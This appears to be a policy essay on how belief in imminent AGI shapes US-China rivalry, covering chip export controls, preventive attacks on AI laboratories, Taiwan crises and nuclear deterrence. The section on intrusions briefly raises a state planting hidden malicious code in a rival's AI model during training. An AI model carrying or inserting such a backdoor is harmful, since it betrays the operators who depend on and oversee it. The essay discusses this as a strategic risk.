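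Chip controls are similar in three ways. One country and its allies control a resource that a rival cannot quickly replace, an alternative source lies within the rival's military reach, and the rival's leaders may think their position will only get worse.

But Japan's navy could not sail without oil, while China's armed forces can fight without the latest Nvidia chips. Chips are also not used up as fuel is, so those already in China keep working. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, smuggle them in, or buy weaker ones from Huawei and other domestic firms. A shortage slows Chinese AI but does not create a deadline by which China must fight or give in.

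Seizing the Dutch oil fields also made more sense for Japan than seizing Taiwan's factories would for China. Japanese engineers repaired many of the damaged oil wells and refineries, but China could not get replacement parts for the most advanced chipmaking machines from the countries that had just cut it off. Japan had few ways to retaliate economically, while China can withhold minerals. Nuclear weapons make a surprise attack on the United States far riskier for the attacker than it was in 1941.

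Japan had also been fighting in China since 1937 when the embargo began, and its leaders saw Washington's terms, which included withdrawal, as the end of their effort to conquer their neighbours. The chip controls, by contrast, have grown over four years, with several reversals. In Powell's account of the commitment problem, slow changes like these leave time for a bargain.

Belief in imminent AGI removes some of these differences. If Chinese leaders thought that AGI would arrive in two years and decide the balance of power, a shortage of chips would look much more like Japan's shortage of oil, because they would have a deadline and weaker chips would be a poor substitute. The comparison is weak for 2026, but it would strengthen if Chinese leaders adopted the most alarming American views about AI.

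### Controls as a substitute for force

The opposite argument is that controls make conflict less likely by keeping the United States comfortably ahead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, set out part of it in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could obtain that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and he feared that China would concentrate more of its effort on military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

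Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls by comparing two futures. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the second, Chinese companies stay only a few months behind, while their government uses AI more widely than its rivals do. Anthropic calls this close race destabilising, mainly because companies would release models without proper safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It expects a large American lead to deter aggression and make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict, so it would benefit commercially from tighter controls.

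This argument looks weaker when applied to preventive attack, because a lead that reassures Washington can alarm Beijing. The worked example of the alarmed leaders can show both effects, keeping their 90 per cent belief that AGI is near, the halved danger and the expected loss of 20 from attacking. The other probabilities are illustrative.

| Leaders | Chance that the rival is first | Chance that AGI is decisive | Loss avoided by attacking | Attack? |
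|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, without controls | 0.8 | 0.85 | 31 | Yes |
| Washington, with controls | 0.4 | 0.85 | 15 | No |
| Beijing, without American controls | 0.5 | 0.85 | 19 | No |
| Beijing, with American controls | 0.8 | 0.85 | 31 | Yes |
| Beijing, with American controls, doubting that AGI is decisive | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 | No |

With these numbers, controls remove Washington's motive to attack and give Beijing one, unless Chinese leaders doubt that AGI would be decisive. Controls can also change the expected loss from attacking. If the two economies separated and that loss fell from 20 to 15, Washington would again be on the verge of attacking, even though the controls had reassured it.

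How safe the policy is therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's latest five-year plan mentions AGI only as something to explore, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in a single project. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet. Anthropic points instead to heavy state spending on AI and chips, and to Chinese strategists who hope AI will help their armed forces overtake America's. Both accounts can be true, since a government may want the best AI without thinking the first country to build AGI will rule the rest.

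If Chinese leaders do not expect a decisive AGI, the controls may well give the United States a lead without frightening China into an attack. But American policy could change their minds. Chinese officials may reason that the United States would not work so hard to deny them chips unless it knew something about what the chips can do. An open effort to secure a permanent lead would alarm them more than a limited military embargo.

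Controls also seem unlikely to satisfy the people most afraid of a rival's AGI. Jacob Stokes wants Washington to deny China AI technology and to study strikes on Chinese data centres, and *Superintelligence Strategy* pairs limits on chip exports with threats of sabotage. Both treat controls as a complement to force. A government might still use controls instead of force, because they give officials a better answer to colleagues who want a riskier policy. But officials can make that argument only while the controls seem to be working.

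Export controls have had mixed results so far. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet it says only that the best American models are at least several months ahead of China's. It attributes the narrow lead to chip smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. If this explanation is right, stopping these practices could lengthen the lead considerably. If Chinese laboratories have instead learned to do more with fewer chips, tighter controls would lengthen it less but provoke China just as much.

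A lead that depends on controls could also become what Trachtenberg called a wasting asset. American leaders who expected China to catch up in chipmaking by the early 2030s might feel pressure to use their advantage before then, as some American officers did after 1945. Anthropic sees little evidence that China will catch up soon and describes the competition as a contest with no finish line. Officials who accept that description have less reason to panic when the lead shrinks.

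### Selling chips while talk of AGI grew

The US government loosened some of the controls in 2025 and 2026 even as AI improved, which suggests that belief in AGI was not the only thing driving them. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and then reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

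A rule that BIS published in January 2026 replaced its presumption of refusing sales of chips such as the H200 to China with case-by-case review, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. The rule limited exports to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and required independent laboratories in the United States to test the chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the government approved sales of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies wanted to sell, according to the congressional figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

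Officials who favoured selling H200 chips to China tended not to believe that AGI was imminent, which fits the view that this belief affects export policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. Transformer points out that the case for cutting off China's chip supply is weaker if AGI is not the goal of the race. Anthropic and many analysts who took AGI more seriously wanted tighter controls. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) includes a warning that H200 sales threatened a key American advantage.

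Money and personal influence are another possible explanation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to sell chips to China, and the government took a share of the proceeds. The sales also fit poorly with the military reasons for the controls. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as connected to China's military. An Nvidia lawyer told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department had shown the company its proposed conditions, and that Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Officials would probably not have let buyers comment on the conditions if they thought these chips would decide the balance of power.

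Beijing responded by restricting imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic processors. In November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000, according to Financial Express. A government that expected a decisive AGI within two or three years would probably have let them all in. Chinese leaders may have feared hidden surveillance features or wanted to avoid relying on a supply that Washington could cut off again, but those are long-term concerns.

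### The rules and sales in late 2026

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and its other licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter. It did not explain why. The January 2026 licensing rule remains in place, so the halt was Nvidia's decision. Washington never approved sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

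The rule that took effect on 19 November deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Such remote access provides an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models. Some commercial uses, such as recommending social media posts, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies. It removes the controls on model weights that the Diffusion Rule had introduced.

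The tightening is weak evidence that the Trump administration had come to expect AGI soon. BIS said it aimed to stop companies from evading existing restrictions, and Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide concern about smuggled chips and possible scrutiny from Congress. The administration also issued the rule days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when it may have wanted something to bargain with.

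Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said Washington would tighten chip export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Chinese analysts told the newspaper that a long halt in H200 sales could speed up China's move to domestic chips.

Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January, and China's suspension of its mineral export ban ends on 27 January. If the talks fail, Beijing could stop selling gallium and germanium to American buyers just before Washington starts cutting off Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia.

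## How could fear of AGI worsen a crisis between the United States and China?

If Washington cuts Chinese companies off from rented chips in 2027, Beijing's reaction will depend partly on whether Chinese leaders expect AGI to settle the balance of power. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and much of it comes from Americans interpreting Chinese documents.

### What Beijing believes about AGI

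In a CNAS study, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He concludes that China's approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide China's AI researchers as it guides Silicon Valley, and he thinks it may never do so.

Some analysts think AGI is not the Chinese government's aim. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, held a study session on AI in April 2025, state television's headline stressed self-reliance and practical applications, according to AEI's *China’s AI Strategy*. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese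 companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, though the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba are exceptions.

Others think China is pursuing AGI as well as practical uses of AI. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, agrees that China is spreading AI through its society faster than the United States but says it has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, finds AGI in the plans of Beijing and other local governments as early as 2020. It also finds targets linked to AGI in the national AI+ plan of August 2025, though Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI. Both could be right if Jamestown counts goals that would help a country reach AGI, but almost any ambitious AI policy would then qualify, even if the government behind it had no interest in AGI.

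Many Chinese experts also doubt that AGI will come from language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Supporters of "embodied AI" expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn by acting in the physical world. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that recent national documents, including the latest five-year plan, mention this approach. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) describes it as China's own path to AGI. A Chinese official who dismisses American chatbots may therefore still expect AGI by another route.

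These doubts make a Chinese attack on American laboratories less likely for now, but they could also leave Beijing unprepared. Delaney warns in his IAPS paper that if language models do lead to superintelligence, American success may blindside China. If Chinese leaders changed their minds within a few weeks, perhaps during a crisis over something else, they would have little time to consider which outcomes they could accept and would have to choose among options that nobody had examined properly.

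Most of this evidence concerns what China is trying to build. Much less of it concerns whether Chinese leaders hold the decisiveness belief, which gives a state more reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, but this makes sense only for leaders who think they could catch up. For them, he notes, attacking American laboratories could be counterproductive, while spying on them would be a priority. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also describes China as an aggressive fast follower and lasting dominance by either country as unlikely. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb, on which the United States soon lost its monopoly.

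Delaney points out that China might be unable to compete even with stolen copies of American models, because it has less computing power to run them. Chinese leaders who concluded this would lose their main reason to stay calm about American progress.

### Why an American belief can alarm China

Chinese leaders could fear Americans who expect AGI to be decisive, even if they don't expect this themselves. An official in Beijing who compares AI to electricity still has to predict what an American president will do. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026). A president who means this might attack Chinese data centres if he thought China was about to win. If he thought America had won, he might make demands over Taiwan or trade that he would not otherwise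 risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) suggests that leaders who thought their military AI was 85 per cent better than an enemy's could feel invincible. Such overconfidence would harm China even if American AI were not exceptional.

Chinese observers may also overestimate how many Americans believe AGI is imminent. An essay on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation, presents President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, along with his 2025 orders on data centres and other AI policies, as part of a strategy for leadership in AGI. But the 2019 order dealt with AI in general, and Dean Ball says most of Trump's later advisers doubted the scenario of self-improving AI. Chinese readers can still see these policies as a single campaign for AGI, much as the Jamestown Foundation sees AGI in Chinese plans that do not mention it.

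Commercial lobbying also makes it harder for officials in Beijing to judge the American government's intentions. An article in The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, argues that American companies are really racing each other and use the threat of a Chinese AGI to oppose regulation. At a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), American experts cautioned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI. But threatening statements spread further than careful ones. The Global Times complained that most mainstream American media had ignored Stokes's proposals, which it took as a sign of tolerance.

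If American officials wrongly believed that China was making a bid for AGI, their fear could lead China to act in ways that seemed to confirm the belief. Chinese leaders who feared an attack on their data centres might move computers underground, restrict what researchers publish and place military guards at laboratories. American analysts who already expected a Chinese bid for AGI would then see these precautions as evidence for it.

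### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most plausible place for fear of AGI to cause a war, because the United States and China could fight over the island even without that fear. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan and deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend the island.

If China began stopping and searching ships bound for Taiwan, without firing on anyone, a president who cared only about the island's political future might respond slowly, with sanctions and naval escorts. A president who expected AGI within two years would worry that each month without new Taiwanese chips was helping China reach it first, and might try to break the blockade at once. In 2023 Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would never let Taiwan's chip factories fall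 into Chinese hands. If Chinese commanders took this as a threat to destroy the factories, they might try to seize or disable nearby American forces before they could act.

Fearon's chapter in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues helps explain why this is dangerous. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the issue. Fearon names Taiwan among the issues that states might care about enough to bid high.

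He does not discuss how fear of AGI would affect the bidding, but his comparison implies that it would raise the bids. If both governments believed that control of Taiwan's factories would decide who built AGI, each would accept more risk to control them or keep them from the other. AGI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even without changing what weapons can do.

Fear of AGI would also affect what the two sides attacked once fighting began. An American strike on a Chinese data centre in peacetime would start a war, which is a strong reason against it, but that reason largely disappears if the two countries are already at war. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on AI sites in the United States would likewise seem less outlandish after hostilities broke out over Taiwan.

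Data centres would be tempting targets even if nobody expected AGI soon, because armed forces use AI to choose what to hit. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, using AI to track and sort them, according to AI Frontiers. A Chinese commander might destroy a data centre only to slow American missile attacks. Officials in Washington who expected AGI soon could see the strike as an attempt to win the AI race under cover of war, and attack Chinese laboratories that had no part in the fighting in response.

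AI could also affect when a war starts. Fearon thinks that much better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan, since Chinese missiles already threaten the ships and bases there. He expects the advantage to fade because the defenders could become harder to hit by using submarines, mobile launchers and dispersed aircraft, and because in the long run better surveillance and firepower should favour the side that does not have to cross open ground. But adapting takes time, and a Chinese leader who believed that AI had given China a brief advantage might feel pressure to attack before the Americans caught up, just as some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it was still weak.

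### False alarms about a rival's progress

In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range bombers than the United States, and later that it had more long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had at most a couple of dozen missiles able to reach America, far fewer than analysts had feared, and a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. Meanwhile, the American build-up had created a real gap in the United States' favor. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to close it, and AI Frontiers lists the mythical bomber and missile gaps among the causes of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

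Officials are more likely to make this mistake about AI because they cannot count it as they count missiles. Experts disagree about what test scores show, and a good score does not reveal how a model would perform in battle.

Fear of AGI may also make leaders react more strongly to small differences in AI capability. AI Frontiers notes that Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, and still thought its navy worth having. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. But policymakers tend to talk about AI as if any country that fell behind would lose everything, so each new model from a rival can look like a catastrophe.

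Alarm over a rival's AI progress can pass, as it did after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, but nobody proposed a violent response. The two countries were not in a military crisis, and DeepSeek had published the model, so American researchers could download and test it. A secret Chinese system that Washington knew about only from a spy would be much harder to assess calmly.

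Suppose a report arrived during a Taiwan crisis claiming that a Chinese laboratory had a system that could do AI research without people. Analysts would normally look for a second source, but in a crisis leaders might have only days to respond. AI Frontiers observes that people under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that the most dangerous American proposals during the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days. Kennedy's advisers had almost a week to argue before he announced a decision, and by then he had turned from an air strike to a blockade.

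Sarah Kreps regards this kind of uncertainty as the main danger. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when neither understood the other's capabilities and limits well. She thinks publishing test results and information about computing power would let governments adjust their expectations gradually. But the missile gap suggests that better information does not calm everyone, since in 1961 it reassured the Americans, who learned that they were ahead, and exposed Soviet weakness. Kreps also concedes that a state opening its AI work to view could lose out to one that kept its own hidden, and that China might prefer secrecy for this reason.

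### Intrusions mistaken for sabotage

If China planned to copy American AGI, it would have to steal some of the technology, so Chinese hackers would have reason to break into American laboratories even if their government did not want to stop the work there. Brundage notes that hackers reportedly got into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from reliable protection against the best state hackers.

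An intruder with enough access to copy a model can often damage it too. In normal times, officials who found such an intruder would probably assume the goal was theft, because theft is common. During a blockade of Taiwan, they could mistake the same intrusion for the start of a campaign against American AI, especially since American agencies already believe that the Chinese Volt Typhoon hackers were preparing for a war.

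Delaney adds that China might plant hidden malicious code in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The claim alone could stop American commanders from trusting the model. Making the claim would be an easy way to weaken an enemy in a crisis, but it could also convince the Americans that a wider attack had begun.

Better defences would reduce this danger but not remove it. Mueller points out that the prospect of failure discourages an attacker only if the attempt is expensive, and some attacks on AI cost very little. A government can attempt these even when they will probably fail, so laboratories will keep finding intruders.

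States have usually answered cyberattacks with sanctions, criminal charges or hacking of their own. But in May 2019, during a larger exchange of rockets and air strikes, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The case suggests that governments are readier to answer hackers with bombs when they are already fighting. It is limited evidence of how the United States or China would respond, because Hamas could not threaten Israel as China can threaten the United States.

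Fearon thinks hacking might keep the peace by making commanders trust their own forces less. If they could not tell whether a failure came from the enemy or from a fault of their own, they would hesitate to begin a complicated operation such as an invasion. He thinks this would be a "mild force for peace" if both sides were about equally exposed. It would probably help most before a crisis. Once commanders expected a war, fear that their weapons would soon stop working could also tempt them to strike while they still could.

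Intrusions into military networks are more dangerous, because some systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites detect launches of both conventional and nuclear missiles. If China attacked them to hide a conventional bombardment of Guam, Washington could think China was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs did in May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. No war has started this way. The risk depends on how much authority governments give to automated systems, and they have good reasons to keep people in charge of anything that could start a war.

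### Would AGI expose nuclear forces?

The most frightening possibility for either government is that its rival's AGI could destroy or disable its nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that this is unlikely. He defines AGI broadly, so his argument also covers superintelligence. He begins by noting that states generally had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities, until nuclear weapons let them destroy the cities first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it, and having thousands more warheads than North Korea has not made the Kim family more compliant.

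AGI could therefore overturn the nuclear balance only if it made possible a disarming first strike, which destroys so many of the enemy's weapons that the enemy cannot retaliate, or provided an almost perfect defence against retaliation.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. A calculation supports Fearon's doubts. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher, in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real enemy. An AGI could run simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions that no one could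 check.

Fearon also argues that there are limits to what any intelligence could know. If a general chooses a plan by flipping a coin in a closed room, the enemy's AGI cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the information. He draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), in which Edward Geist argues that combining signals from many sensors to track a well-hidden nuclear force may be too hard a computation for any machine.

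A cyberattack is a more serious challenge to the calculation, because one flaw in a command network could disable every launcher at once. Fearon replies that such damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. The defender could also disconnect its systems and use codes printed on paper. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in a world with mind control.

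Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. An enemy could fire missiles that change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys, or avoid missiles altogether by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon cites Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used drones smuggled deep into Russia, to show that smuggling can succeed even against a watchful state. The attack also showed that cheap drones can destroy part of a nuclear force, since some of the aircraft hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, though the drones could not reach Russia's submarines or missiles.

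Invading a nuclear power would therefore remain too dangerous even for a state with AGI. Fearon concludes that developing AGI second would not leave the United States or China at the other's mercy, so neither has good reason to take extreme risks to develop it first. New weapons would also require factories, trained crews and thousands of practical decisions, giving the rival time to respond.

A Lowy Institute commentary argues, by contrast, that the advantage of being first to AGI is so large that mutual deterrence "dissolves", and that both governments will rush to launch unsafe systems before the other can. But it assumes the decisive advantage that Fearon disputes and doesn't explain how AGI would get past hidden submarines. It is more convincing as an account of how leaders who already believed in that advantage might reason.

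### Better tracking of submarines and missiles

Fearon's argument applies to nuclear forces that are well hidden and well protected, and AI may make them harder to hide. A paper by OpenAI on AI and international security describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would be where it would otherwise have been in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one made its first patrol, the science of finding them would be fifty years ahead of what their designers expected it to be at the end of the submarines' service.

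This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and laboratories cannot speed up every test at sea by a factor of ten. Destroying a submarine also takes more than finding it. But the example shows a weakness in Fearon's view that defenders can adapt, because governments can change codes within days but need decades to produce a new class of submarines. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines became easy to find in the oceans, countries could keep their missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. They would still have to get the submarines there and build bases for them.

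China has more to fear than the United States because it has far fewer warheads and its missile submarines are noisier and easier to track. AI Frontiers reports that governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm a missile attack and decide how to respond, and that boost-glide weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors, could cut this to less than ten. A country that cannot count on its submarines to survive is under more pressure to fire its other missiles on a warning that may be false.

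Measures that protect nuclear forces can look like preparations to use them. If Chinese leaders feared that American AI had located their mobile missiles, they might order the launchers to scatter, and American satellites would detect nuclear missiles leaving their bases during a crisis. Fearon accepts that the steps states take to restore their deterrents could be costly and dangerous. One of his suggestions, programming missiles in isolation so that they need no contact after launch, reminds him of *Dr. Strangelove*, the film in which an automatic Soviet weapon destroys the world.

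### The pressure to strike first

Brundage fears that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent would strike first, even on incomplete information, and thinks the Cold War is less reassuring than people suppose. The superpowers took years to develop the ideas, habits and contacts that made mutual deterrence fairly stable, while AI companies often change their relative positions within weeks. A government might believe it had only a few months before it lost the ability to retaliate.

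Fearon writes mainly about what AGI could do, and Brundage about what frightened leaders might believe, so both could be right. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear attack just because AGI has improved the odds. He worries more about a serious crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first, and he acknowledges that panic is more likely if AGI seems close.

A rough calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Let the loss from being struck first be 100, and let F be the loss from striking first, after the enemy retaliates with whatever survives. Let W be the loss that leaders expect if they wait and no attack comes, because the rival's AGI may later neutralise their weapons. If q is the probability that the enemy is about to strike, striking first looks better when

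F < 100q + W(1 − q).

| Loss from striking first (F) | Expected later loss from a rival's AGI (W) | How sure leaders must be that an attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 95% |
| 95 | 30 | 93% |
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 60 | 30 | 43% |

The numbers are illustrative, and a leader facing a loss of 60 might reasonably refuse to act on them, since that could mean millions of deaths. Fear of a rival's future AGI barely changes the decision when a first strike hardly reduces the damage, but it matters a great deal when leaders believe a first strike would spare them much of it. Fearon's argument therefore directly answers Brundage's warning, if leaders accept the argument.

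### Whether leaders would be reassured

Leaders have ignored this kind of reassurance before. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme of defences, soon nicknamed Star Wars, that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Soviet scientists who studied it concluded that the Soviet Union could defeat it with cheaper countermeasures. Soviet leaders still treated it as a serious threat, and at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan confined the programme to the laboratory.

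Gorbachev dropped that condition for a narrower missile treaty the following year, partly because Soviet scientists had persuaded him that the defences would not work. Analysts did eventually calm a leader, but it took about four years. The Soviet Union never attacked the programme. States that doubt their deterrents have usually built new weapons instead, as with Russia's work on Poseidon. That record is encouraging if competition over AI is slow, but less so if leaders think they have two years or begin to doubt their deterrents during a fight over Taiwan.

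An attacker would have to be almost certain that a disarming strike would work, and Fearon gives strong reasons why nobody could be. But this is less reassuring to a leader who fears being attacked, because such a leader needs much less evidence to worry. If no one can test whether AGI could find every Chinese launcher, Chinese generals cannot rule it out, even though American generals cannot rely on it. China's smaller arsenal makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

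A Chinese leader might accept that the United States cannot disarm China today but fear that American AI will make it possible in five years. Such a leader would have little reason to attack American nuclear forces, since that would bring the retaliation that Fearon describes. Sabotaging American AI laboratories would seem much less dangerous. Fearon argues that the threat does not justify such an extreme step, but a few senior officials who disagree with him and think they can keep the sabotage secret would be enough for a government to try it.

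## How likely is a preventive attack, and how good is the evidence?

Much of the research on whether governments would attack a rival's AI programme comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash published a working paper on the question in May 2025 and later revised it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what would happen to international stability if rapid AI progress continued, without judging whether anyone can build AGI.

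They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They assume that rapid progress continues, so someone who expects it to stall should consider a war over AGI even less likely.

### What would push leaders towards an attack

In the RAND framework, the pressure to attack depends on four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the study:

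- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well the possible kinds of preventive action would work
- how much those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because they expect a war or because they expect the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger

Belief that conflict is inevitable helps explain why a state fears one growing power more than another. In the late 1940s, American officials worried far more about a Soviet bomb than a British one, though Britain was also working on nuclear weapons. If American and Chinese leaders became certain of a war over Taiwan, each side would fear the other's AGI more, even if their views of what AGI could do stayed the same.

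Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect power to shift rapidly and the first state's lead to last. How rapidly power would shift after AGI arrives is a separate question from how soon it will arrive.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a simpler lesson in his newsletter. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. But according to the study, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that using force would not start a general war that might destroy them anyway. A leader could be AGI-pilled and still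 doubt that force would work or that the war would stay small.

Leaders would need to hold several beliefs at once to attack, which is a reason to expect attacks to be rare, but how rare depends on whether the beliefs tend to go together. Suppose a country's leaders have a 30 per cent chance of coming to hold each of the three beliefs. If the beliefs are independent, the chance of holding all three is under 3 per cent. But a leader who thinks AI is extraordinarily powerful may also think that AI-assisted hackers could quietly wreck the rival's project. If holding one belief made each of the others 70 per cent likely, the chance of holding all three would be about 15 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how closely the beliefs are linked.

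### Attacking to keep a monopoly

The finding about monopolies is surprising because a country with the world's only AGI seems to have the least to fear, and because most of the public argument concerns states about to lose the race. Stokes wants Washington to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough, and MAIM is based on the assumption that a state that is behind will sabotage the one ahead.

A government that already has AGI may also have the best opportunity to attack. Before AGI exists, leaders have to guess whether it is close, how powerful it will be and which foreign projects matter. A government with AGI would know much of this from experience and would have a better idea of what signs to look for abroad. It might also be able to use its AGI to break into a rival's networks, which would make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. In Powell's model, the state that expects to lose power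 relative to its rival is the one with a reason to attack, and the only government with AGI would expect this if a competitor were close behind.

The calm leaders in the earlier worked example show how this could change a decision. They held back because they expected an attack to save them a loss of 5 but bring a loss of 20. Suppose their own country now has AGI and they think a rival is 90 per cent likely to follow. Because they have AGI too, they would lose less from a rival's, say 50 instead of 100. If they still think AGI is 50 per cent likely to be decisive and that an attack would halve the danger, the attack saves them about 11. They would still hold back if attacking brought a loss of 20, but they would attack if their AGI made sabotage so easy and deniable that the expected loss fell below 11.

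Past attacks on nuclear programmes partly fit this pattern. When Israel bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria, most analysts believed it was the only country in the region with nuclear weapons. But the United States had a worldwide monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme.

A monopolist also has the same alternatives to attacking as any other frightened state, and can pursue them from a stronger position. For example, it can keep improving its systems so that a rival's first AGI is already out of date. If AGI turns out not to be decisive, the monopolist will probably find out first, and will then have little reason to fight for its monopoly.

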